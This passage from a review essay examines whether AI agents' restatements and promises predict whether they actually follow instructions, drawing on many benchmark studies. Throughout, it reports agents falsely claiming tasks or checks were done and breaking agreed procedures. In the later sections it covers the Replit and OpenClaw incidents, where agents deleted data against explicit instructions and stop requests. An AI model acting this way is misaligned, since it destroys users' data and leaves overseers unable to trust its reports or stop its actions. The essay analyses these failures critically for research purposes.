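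This failure was typical in that the agent gave up, as GPT-6 Astra did in 76% of its failed robot runs. In the other 24%, it declared the task done when it was not. When an agent gives up, the user can at least see that the work is unfinished, which was not clear from the ticked checklists in DriftBench. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed robot runs, apparently because it misjudged the final state from the camera views.

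Success also fell as the tasks became harder to execute. Liu and colleagues graded difficulty by how demanding the work was, without considering the rule. In the main experiment, which covered all 160 tasks but only one version of each rule, Claude Opus 5.5 with text rules solved 97.2% of easy computer tasks, 89.2% of medium ones and 59.5% of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 57.1% of easy robot tasks and at most 8.3% of hard ones, which require fine manipulation or a long series of steps. Misunderstanding the rules can hardly explain declines this large when the model answers almost every question about them correctly.

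An agent could fail a task because it is so badly designed that nobody could do it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents manage inventory, makes the related point that researchers can attribute a loss to an agent's failure to act on what it knows only if they compare the agent with a baseline that had no more information. ICLWorld has a rough version of this comparison. Before release, a person completed every task version through the same interface, so the camera views and buttons were sufficient for someone with the skill to use them.

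Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, found a similar limit in robot policies, models trained to turn camera images and a command into movements. They ran each of 120 simulated tasks ten times with each form of instruction. When the command described only the user's goal, a policy called π0.5 succeeded in 22.8% of runs. When the command named every action, object and destination, success rose to 38.0%, so most runs still failed even with fully specified instructions.

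Some of those remaining failures disappeared when the researchers changed how they delivered the same commands. Giving the policy π0-FAST one step at a time, instead of the whole list at once, raised its success rate on multi-step tasks from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps added another 11.8 points for π0.5. Neither change gave the robot new information about the task. The instructions were already complete, so asking these policies to confirm them could not have produced the same gains.

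### Failures that skill does not fully explain

The computer tasks are harder to interpret. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra failed 52 computer runs across the text and video rules. The scoring program gave partial credit in 14, either because the agent had handled some items correctly or because it had applied the rule but not finished the rest of the work. The other 38 runs earned no credit. In some of those, the agent may have got stuck before the rule mattered, and in others it may have reached that step and done it wrong.

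Results across the three versions of each rule suggest that something besides skill is involved. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 37 computer tasks under each version, with each task's goal and starting situation unchanged. It succeeded in 18 tasks under version A, 18 under version B and 28 under version C, but in only 14 under all three. It got only three of the 111 questions wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents do better when a rule agrees with what they would tend to do anyway. In the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximize the score or the merged tiles, which are ordinary aims in that game, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. When models had to label the difficulty of programming problems, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd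 or even.

This resembles the finding that coding agents comply less with rules that oppose their habits. But the versions may also take different amounts of work. Finding the cell nearest a corner is simpler than adding up the clues around every candidate, so ICLWorld's results cannot show how much of the difference comes from habit. Version C was also the hardest of the three for the two weaker models, so no version was easier for every model.

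A poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) isolates the problem better. Agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand and the rule for choosing an action, then announce a decision. In 33.4% of the errors, the agent stated plausible numbers and the correct rule, but its decision did not follow from them. In one hand, the rule called for a raise if the chance of winning exceeded the price by more than 0.05. The agent put the chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167, but decided against raising because its hand had only "marginal strength."

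Such a model can easily compare two numbers, and the agent had just written both down. Here it followed a judgment nobody had asked for instead of the rule. Another 37.8% of the errors came from bad estimates, which are failures of skill, and the rest were close calls. The agent stated the rule correctly in the examples of the first two kinds of error, so a user could not have predicted from the restatement which kind was about to occur.

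### Robots that choose the wrong object

A robot can also fail by moving skilfully towards the wrong thing. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested nine robot policies in scenes where several tasks were possible, so a policy had to use the instruction to choose one. It scored selecting the right target and completing the movement separately.

In scenes that matched its training, π0.5 scored 99.1% for selection and 98.5% for execution on instructions about spatial relations. When the researchers swapped the positions of the objects and left the instructions unchanged, the scores fell to 45.5% and 43.8%. Since the two scores remained close, the arm seems to have moved competently once the policy had picked the right object. The policy lacked a reliable way to connect the words to the objects in front of it.

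Guo and colleagues also compared answers with actions. They asked the part of π0.5 that handles images and language 20 questions about the identities, colors and positions of objects, and it got three right. Even in the episodes that matched those three answers, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time.

This is weak evidence about restatements because it rests on only three correct answers, and the questions were about the scene, not the instruction. A robot could correctly say that the cup is red without understanding that it should pick up the cup. The model gave 17 wrong answers, so its main problem was describing the scene.

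A better language model did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly. Guo and colleagues combined it with a component that generates movements and trained the combined model on the robot tasks. The combined model's selection score was 67.9% in familiar scenes and 6.3% after the objects changed places. When they added questions about images to the training to preserve the model's ability to answer them, the score after the objects changed places was still only between 0% and 3.5%.

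In these policies, one component interprets the image and the words, and another generates the movement. The first could represent the scene correctly while the second makes poor use of that representation. In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra both answers the question and chooses which buttons to press, so answering and acting are not divided in this way.

### Defining a concept and using it

People have good reason to trust a correct explanation from another person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize that reason in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and argue that it may not apply to models.

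"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f\**. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same way, and one question about the definition will expose the mistake.

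A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that exposes every wrong interpretation a person might hold, so a person who answers them all correctly must hold the correct interpretation, *f\**. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people do not, it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding.

To measure it, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers then tested whether it could use it:

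| Task, after a correct definition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55, where 1 is as bad as guessing |
| Write an example under given conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 |

The first figure is on a different scale because guessing would be right half the time. It corresponds to about 27.5% of answers being wrong. In one example, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write the required rhyme, and then recognized that its words did not rhyme.

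The parallel with restating an instruction is close but imperfect. A model learns the definition of a haiku in training, where it may have seen many versions, whereas a user's instruction is in the context. The paper also reports failure rates only for concepts the models defined correctly, which is not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. A correct definition may therefore still have been somewhat informative.

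The researchers also did not give the same tasks to people. They argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, which is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for judging psychological biases in Reddit posts. Their result on harder tests is more useful here. They simulated requiring a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding. This only modestly improved predictions of its performance on ten further examples.

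The researchers also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had written fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement between the two answers and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.04. Yet its failure rates in the first experiment were 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52, no better overall than those of the other models, which shows that a model can judge its own examples with almost perfect consistency and still apply a concept wrongly.

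All of these models are old, and their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But models still apply rules inconsistently. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested newer open models on visual puzzles, each with ten test queries that shared one rule. Models often solved some of a puzzle's queries and failed others. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an overall accuracy of 63.48%.

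### Whether the gap is built into language models

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the way models are built and trained gives them separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, correctly described how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9.

Zhang's argument has three parts. First, a model's representation of a token reflects every context in which the token appeared in training, so "9.11" is associated with a date and software versions as well as a quantity. Second, the network cannot perform exact operations such as multiplication and must rely on stored patterns. Third, training to predict the next token does not connect explanations of multiplication with worked examples, so nothing makes the explanations guide the calculations. Zhang concludes from the first two parts that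 "reliable execution is impossible."

The second part does not support such a strong conclusion. Zhang notes that these layers compute functions made of straight-line pieces, which can never equal *x* × *y* everywhere. But a model that writes a number only has to rank the correct digit above the other nine, and an approximation can do that. Zhang also mistakenly places multiplication outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that count their inputs. Multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in that class.

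For the third part, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, as an equation and as a sentence about a practical situation. In the internal representations of LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the explanations were separate from the other two forms. One would expect this of texts worded so differently, so it does not show that the model produces one form without using another.

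Other research also makes it unlikely that a model lacks the necessary information when it acts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied models that estimated a hidden fact correctly but chose actions that did not fit it. The researchers could still read the fact from the layers where the action was forming. This favors a weaker version of Zhang's idea, in which the information is available but the model uses it poorly.

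Zhang's own multiplication tests show that a written procedure can guide a model's work. Without one, and with no tools or intermediate steps allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly multiplied 10.5% of pairs of five-digit numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash none. When Zhang supplied a step-by-step plan, Claude solved 20 of 20 problems and Gemini 19, but GPT-4o solved only 1. On ten-digit numbers, all three models failed every problem. Claude and Gemini got 95% to 100% of the individual steps right but made mistakes when adding up the results.

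This pattern has a simpler explanation than separate pathways. Stating a rule takes one correct answer, while carrying it out can take dozens of correct steps in a row. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects them would complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time, even if it could always state the rule.

The agents people now use can carry out a stated rule, so the claim that their architecture makes this impossible is false. With one version of each rule, the strongest agents of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 82% and 76% to 77% of ICLWorld's 110 computer tasks, respectively. Liu and colleagues had disabled the agents' built-in tools, so the agents could not write a program to do the work. Supplying a stated rule raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 5.4% to 67.6%, which shows that a stated rule can guide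 execution.

Zhang's claim is narrower than that wording suggests, since the paper concerns models without tools or explicit reasoning aids. The agents in ICLWorld used a high level of reasoning and saw the result of each action before choosing the next. Their success doesn't show whether a model could do equally well in a single pass, but it does count against Zhang's expectation that models trained to reason would probably face similar limits.

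*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined whether models recognized that a task required an external tool and whether they then used one. In an ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, recognizing the need for a tool without using one was 42.58 percentage points more common than using one without recognizing the need. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points. For arithmetic and other procedures that a model can write as code, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having an interpreter run the code, so that the model doesn't make mistakes following its own steps.

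The agents still failed often. GPT-6 Astra's 76% to 77% came from version C, under which it did best on computer tasks. Under versions A and B it succeeded in fewer than half of the computer tasks in the subset, and with a robot even the best agents failed about three-quarters of the time.

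## What agents agree to do and what their logs show

The robot agents in ICLWorld failed mostly because the work was hard. Opening fifty files one at a time is easy for a coding agent, which only has to repeat a simple command. If an agent agrees to do that and then doesn't, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

### Restatements and promises

Suppose a user asks an agent to open each file separately. The agent might restate the request ("You want each file opened separately"), which the user can check immediately, or promise to carry it out ("I will open each file separately"), which the user can't check until the agent has acted. A bare "Yes" is also a promise, but it doesn't show how the agent interpreted the request.

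A person who promises to do something implies that they can do it and will put it ahead of competing aims, as well as that they understand the request. Others rely on promises partly because people usually face consequences for breaking them. A model can produce a promise as easily as a restatement, and it loses nothing if its work doesn't match what it promised.

Models sometimes make promises they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that run only when the user writes to them. They gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. When the models had no suitable tool and no information about when they would run, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made an impossible promise or falsely reported the action as done in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in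 4.4%, although it judged its own replies.

Every model sometimes promised an action without calling a suitable tool that was available. Setting a reminder requires a scheduler entry, so if the log has none, the user can tell immediately that the promise is empty. If an agent promises to open fifty files separately, there is no single step to look for, and the user can only find out whether it kept the promise by checking the rest of the log.

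Models also break promises they could keep. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six standard games in which players publicly announce a move and then choose one in private. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did so without acknowledging it. That figure includes departures that left every player better off. Players in a game also have reasons to change their move that an agent reading files doesn't have, so the rate can't be applied to users' instructions.

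### Why a process instruction needs a log

Scoring only the finished work can miss a violation of a process instruction. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the example of an airline customer who has seven reservations and asks an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent has to look up all seven, cancel the two that conflict and verify that the cancellations went through. The benchmark scores only the final state of the database and the agent's final message, so an agent that skipped the verification would leave the same database and could still get full marks.

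An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log of its steps. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of coding agents' work. In at least 10 of them, the agent failed to verify its work as instructed. Some agents claimed that every check had passed when checks had failed or the necessary tools were missing, and others ran narrower checks than the user had requested. The ticked checklists in DriftBench were similarly unreliable. A log avoids this problem because the software running the agent writes it.

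### Fifty files and a batch tool

Shin's *The Compliance Gap* (May 2026) compared models' promises with such logs. In the main task, a model had to check 50 files, some of which contained planted errors. It had one tool that read a single file and another that processed the whole set in one call. In the paper's opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open each file individually with the reading tool and to use no scripts or other agents. The assistant replies "Yes" and then processes all 50 files in one batched call.

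The verbal compliance rate is the share of sessions in which the model claims in its text to follow the process instruction. The actual compliance rate is the share in which it followed the instruction, according to the log. Shin calls the difference the compliance gap. Shin also measured the share of files that the model opened individually.

Each of six models did the task ten times under each of four framings, for a total of 240 sessions. Shin summarizes the framings as "check these files" (None), "as a senior auditor" (Authority), "deadline tomorrow" (Urgency) and "do NOT batch read" (Override). The table shows the share of files that each model opened individually.

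| Model | None | Authority | Urgency | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 60% | 70% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Under the None framing, no model opened files individually in any of the 60 sessions, yet the verbal compliance rate across the six models was at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

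Compliance varied widely between tasks. In further experiments, Shin asked the same models to report on each item before moving to the next, to read three sources individually before comparing them, to mask private data before analyzing it, and to record a reason for every decision.

| Model | Read files | Report as you go | Compare sources | Mask private data | Record reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
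| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 52% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 90% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 92% |
| Mean | 0% | 63% | 20% | 4% | 97% |

Shin's explanation is that training rewards text people like to read. Giving a reason for every decision makes an answer look more helpful, whereas masking names before an analysis adds work that the reader never sees. The results fit this explanation, but the 97% is less surprising than it looks. Recorded reasons appear in the finished work, so an instruction to record them is barely a process instruction.

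The masking result is more troubling. The models skipped the required sequence in 96% of sessions, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. A user who shared private data because the model had promised to mask it first would have good reason to object.

To test how much the batch tool mattered, Shin removed it from the file-reading task. The average share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%, though across only three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 100%, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 24%. The first two were evidently able to read files individually, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their earlier failures. But without the batch tool, this was the obvious way to do the task, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had become more obedient.

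Shin also tried correcting the models partway through. After one message, they complied in 30 of 30 sessions under the default framing. A user who noticed the shortcut could easily reverse it, whatever its cause.

### What the models were told

The 0% figure comes from the None framing, and it is unclear whether the models given that framing were also told to read each file individually. Shin summarizes the framing only as "check these files", but describes the task as "read each file individually". If Shin added the framing to that instruction, all six models ignored a direct request. If the framing replaced the instruction, the models were free to use the batch tool, so using it was not disobedience. The list of experiments in the paper's appendix gives the number of framings but not the prompts.

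The verbal scores support the first interpretation because they count claims to follow the user's process instruction, and a model can hardly agree to follow an instruction it never received. Shin presents the result as agreement to a stated procedure, though a lenient scorer might have counted any reply like "Yes, I'll check these files."

The results under the other framings make the second interpretation hard to dismiss. A deadline gives a model a reason to take the shortcut, yet models read an average of 75% of files individually under the Urgency framing. This would make sense if the Urgency prompt included the instruction to read files individually and the None prompt did not. That difference would also explain why all six models scored exactly zero under the None prompt. In smaller experiments with three models each, Shin found the same score at three temperature settings and in three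 professional domains.

Neither interpretation explains all the results. GPT-4o scored 0% under Override, the framing that explicitly forbade batch reading, but did much better when the prompt mentioned an auditor or a deadline.

The models' results under the more explicit framings were mixed. They opened 67% of files individually on average, and half of the 18 combinations of model and framing scored 90% or more. In another experiment, Shin varied where an instruction appeared. Compliance was 26% when it was in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated it. The file-reading results show at most that these models often took an available shortcut while sounding agreeable. They do not show that models generally ignore a clear process instruction.

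They also can't show how well a promise predicts compliance. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires compliant sessions in which to count promises, and none of the 60 default sessions complied. The compliance gap can't replace that ratio, because it subtracts one overall rate from another without matching promises to outcomes. If a model made promises in half of its sessions and complied in half, with no connection between the two, its gap would be zero even though its promises didn't help predict compliance.

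Shin, the paper's only author, tested six models from 2024 and 2025. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested whether newer coding agents follow engineering constraints on how to make a software change. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a coding tool called Cline, met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed the entire checklist of constraints in only 19.0% of tasks. It completed the work in 43.6% of tasks, so in at least 24.6% of tasks it completed the work without passing the checklist.

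*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a similar problem with legal requirements. Explicit instructions to comply improved agents' scores, but not enough to make the agents reliable. So newer agents still break instructions about how to work, though nowhere near every time.

Shin also overstates the work's novelty by claiming that no earlier benchmark measured whether a model followed the user's procedure. *OctoBench* had already introduced a test of instruction following for coding agents in January 2026, and in March *Willful Disobedience* checked agents' logs for procedural violations.

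### Whether training makes a gap inevitable

Shin uses a theorem to argue that such a gap is bound to arise when developers train models on human preferences, where people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the text, while the user cares about what the model does.

Under these assumptions, two models could both write "I will read each file individually" and receive the same reward, even though one opens the files and the other calls the batch tool. Training would not favor the model that opens the files, which is a reason to be careful about judging agents by what they write.

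Shin draws the stronger conclusion that models will, on average, promise more than they do. But a reward that can't distinguish the two models doesn't favor the one that cheats, either. The proof gets a gap only by assuming, in its last step, that models will promise whatever sounds helpful and then do whatever takes the least effort. This may well be true of many models, but it is an empirical premise that doesn't follow from a text-only reward. It also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the procedure for comparing sources in every session, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

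The assumption about rewards also fits chatbots better than current agents. Developers now train many agents partly on outcomes, such as whether their code passes a set of tests. An agent can lose reward if a shortcut makes it miss errors. But it still gets full reward if the shortcut doesn't change the result, so training on outcomes alone would not teach it to open files separately.

However, a reward can depend on the steps themselves. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a framework, meant for both training and measurement, that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against a required procedure. Shin accepts that the theorem does not apply to such rewards, so any gap it predicts results from one way of training models, not from language models as such.

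### How much the text reveals

Shin's other theorem is supposed to show that nobody, human or machine, can detect the compliance gap by reading a model's text. Shin paired it with an experiment in which ten non-experts classified 29 matched pairs of sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance. One of the ten had information about the tool calls, so the main results cover the other nine.

Those nine raters barely agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.130. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Raters guessing at random would usually have got a few of those right, so the nine seem to have leaned towards a harsher verdict.

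Six language models that judged the same material averaged between 40% and 53% correct, and the best result was 60%. Calling every session compliant would have been correct for 15 of the 29 sessions (52%), a higher baseline than the 33% Shin uses for random guessing among three categories. The models therefore showed little sign of telling compliant sessions from the rest, though 29 sessions are far too few to show that no judge could.

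The theorem is meant to provide that general result. It divides behavior into the part that someone could predict from the text and a remainder, and defines the compliance gap in terms of the remainder. The text can't predict the remainder on average, because the remainder is defined as what the best prediction from the text misses. But a user wants to know what the agent did, including the predictable part.

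A hypothetical agent ends half of its sessions with remarks on each file and the other half with one general summary. It complied by opening the files separately in 80% of the sessions with remarks and 20% of those with a summary. Before the user reads the report, the chance of compliance is therefore 50%. It rises to 80% if the report has remarks on each file and falls to 20% if it has a general summary. The likelihood ratio for remarks is 4, so they are far more informative than any restatement in DriftBench, but the user still can't tell which sessions are the exceptions.

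Shin's proof excludes this example by assuming that the remainder has the same distribution whatever the text looks like. If compliance is binary, that can hold only when the text gives either no information about compliance or complete information. Shin sets aside the second case, so the proof assumes what it is supposed to establish.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of real coding sessions. The 5,851 sessions in their collection contain 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

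The reports carried a little information about what the agents had done. They were no more complete in sessions that went well than in sessions that later needed human correction. Neither measure shows whether an agent followed a particular process instruction, which might be easier or harder to detect than its actions in general.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans agents had stated earlier in the session. A stated plan is close to a promise because it tells the user what the agent is going to do. In general, the reports were no more like the plans than like the actions. But the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the actions. If that also holds for promises made to users, reports are least trustworthy when agents stray furthest from their promises, which is when users most need accurate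 reports.

### Two agents that broke explicit instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin said that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes.

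The agent then recited a rule it had broken. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), it wrote that it had disregarded directives to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" and had "panicked." It also told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway and kept going despite three messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to end it. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds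 of emails.

Yue said the same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox, by Yue's account, was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces earlier messages with a summary, and the summary left out the instruction. If so, this was one of the rare situations in which asking the agent to restate the instruction could have helped, because its failure to do so after compaction would have shown Yue the problem before the deletions began.

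Compaction doesn't explain why the deletions continued after Yue sent messages to stop them. The software may not have passed the messages to the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued.

Afterwards the agent apologized and promised, "It won't happen again," according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By Tang and colleagues' test, the agent has no way to keep that promise unless the software stores the rule where later sessions will read it.

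These cases show that a deployed agent can break an explicit instruction and do real damage. They don't show how often this happens, because people post about an agent that wipes a database but rarely about one that asks for permission and waits. They also can't show whether restating a rule predicts following it, because cases where an agent restated a rule and obeyed it are rarely reported.

Larger collections of incidents don't show how often agents fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents with AI agents. Those that involved no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but the catalog doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people may have been using agents more or reporting failures more readily. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) draws on users' own posts, including one about a Gemini coding agent that pushed code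 to a live repository against explicit instructions. Users choose what to post, so a failure rate can't be calculated from this collection either.

Studies of ordinary sessions are more useful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions for signs that agents and developers were at odds. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up 22.58% of the episodes the first study found, not of all sessions.

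The Replit agent's confession does not show that the agent was taking the rule into account when it deleted the database. By the time it wrote the confession, its context presumably contained the rule, the record of the deletion and Lemkin's complaint. A model could use those to recite the rule correctly even if the rule had played no part in its earlier choices. A person might say they "panicked" after such a mistake, but no log entry could confirm that the agent did. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, which is another reason not to take its account of itself at face value.

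A better test would be to give the agent the conversation as it stood just before the deletion and ask it to restate the rule. But a correct answer would show only that the agent could still find the rule at that point.

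## Whether restating an instruction changes what a model does

The restatement probes in DriftBench and ICLWorld could not affect how the models did their tasks. But when a user asks a model to restate its task, the answer stays in the context and may change what the model does next.

### How a restatement could help or harm

Suppose the landlord's model writes "at most 120 words, no technical terms, caretaker's number at the end" immediately before the notice. The word limit is now right next to the text it applies to, instead of several messages back. The model might also clarify "technical terms" by writing that it will avoid words like "stopcock" and "isolation valve." People get a similar benefit from if-then plans, which tie an intention to the moment to act on it.

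But if the model misreads 120 as 1,200 and restates it that way, the wrong number is now closer than the right one to where the model writes its answer. Something similar happened in DriftBench, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the wrong population limit. A restatement also gives the model more text to take into account. And if the instruction forbids a word, restating it repeats the word, which may *prime* the model, making it more likely to use the word.

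The balance probably depends on whether software or the model writes the restatement. Software can copy an instruction exactly, but a model that writes its own version may get it wrong.

### Asking a small model to list its rules first

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested this with scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as writing in capitals, staying under 80 words or ending with a set phrase. Programs checked every reply.

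The researchers measured persistence, the share of current rules that a reply follows, and re-enactment, the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still follows. The re-enactment measure leaves out rules that replies often satisfy by chance. A conversation counted as a success only if every reply followed all the current rules and none of the withdrawn ones.

They ran 240 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, before giving it any further training. They then repeated the conversations, prompting the model to begin each reply with a structured summary of the current and withdrawn rules. A program removed the summary before checking the reply.

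| | Plain chat | Summary first |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Re-enactment | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Successful conversations | 27.5% | 8.8% |

Writing the summary made every measure worse, and only 0.3% of the summaries were correct. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a summary had to match the program's record exactly, and a person might have accepted some that the program rejected. But many of the errors were real. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task and never listed a rule as withdrawn.

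The harm could have come from errors in the model's summaries or from having to write a structured list before every reply. Varshney and Yadav had no comparison in which the model wrote a list of something else, so they could not separate the two explanations. In a second set of 300 conversations, software kept a correct list of the current rules and added it to every user message. This raised persistence from 79.9% to 87.7% and success from 29.0% to 39.0%. A correct list in the context evidently helped, so the mere presence of a list does not explain the harm in the first experiment.

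Small models also complied less in a test closer to free paraphrase, in which researchers told them to write out their thinking before answering. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), this lowered average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks from 72.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.6 to 57.5 for Ministral-8B. The researchers attribute the drop to shallow reasoning that paraphrased the instruction, sometimes omitting a constraint, without working out how to follow the instruction.

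That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, since paraphrasing was only part of what the models wrote. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers had the models think in one step and then gave them the original instruction again along with those thoughts. The scores were 71.2 and 64.1, still slightly worse than answering directly. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found, in tests of 15 models, that explicit reasoning can reduce instruction following.

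### Learning to track a rule without obeying it

Varshney and Yadav next trained the model to write better summaries. They first gave it examples of correct summaries and replies that followed the summarized rules. The model then generated its own summaries and replies, and the researchers trained it on the turns where the summary was exactly right and the reply passed every check.

A final 17-minute stage used preference training on 931 pairs of replies. In most pairs, the rejected reply followed a rule that had been withdrawn and the preferred reply did not.

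The table gives results for conversations that used only kinds of rules from training, and for a broader set in which 6 of the 18 kinds were new.

| Rules | Stage | Correct summaries | Persistence | Re-enactment | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Untrained, plain chat | none written | 79.5% | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| Familiar | After summary training | 91.6% | 93.7% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
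| Familiar | After preference training | 89.3% | 90.4% | 4.2% | 55.4% |
| Some new | Untrained, plain chat | none written | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Some new | After summary training | 51.0% | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| Some new | After preference training | 50.0% | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |

The summary training improved the model's summaries, and it could nearly always say which familiar rules the user had withdrawn. Yet it re-enacted those rules about twice as often as before, and wrong summaries were too rare to account for most of these cases. Preference training then cut re-enactment by more than four-fifths, while the accuracy of the summaries barely changed. These results suggest that re-enactment did not come mainly from losing track of the rules.

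With some new rules, half of the summaries were wrong, but after preference training the model re-enacted fewer withdrawn rules than it had before any training. These results also support the conclusion that tracking a rule and obeying it are at least partly separate skills, and that training can improve either without the other.

The summaries didn't cause the rise in re-enactment. With some new rules, a model that had similar training but never wrote summaries had a re-enactment rate of 27.7%. Even training on single requests, where nobody withdraws a rule, raised the rate from 13.0% to 16.4%. Learning to follow rules seems to have made models keep following them after the user had dropped them. The training kept only good replies, so it never showed the model that re-enacting a rule was a mistake.

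Varshney and Yadav checked that the content of the preference pairs mattered. When they swapped the labels on half of the pairs, re-enactment stayed at 24.2%. When every pair concerned a rule still in force, it rose to 28.4%. When they repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, summary training barely changed re-enactment, from 23.0% to 22.0%, and preference training lowered it to 14.4%.

The paper's closest thing to a direct test of restating is a secondary comparison of the same model with and without its written summary, made after the summary training. With some new rules, writing the summary raised success from 24.0% to 32.7% and persistence from 82.5% to 85.3%, but re-enactment was 24.6% either way. With familiar rules, re-enactment was 25.8% with the summary and 20.3% without it. A mostly correct restatement may have helped the model follow current rules without helping it drop old ones.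 However, the model had learned to reply after a summary, so removing it may have hurt simply because the model was no longer replying in the way it was trained to.

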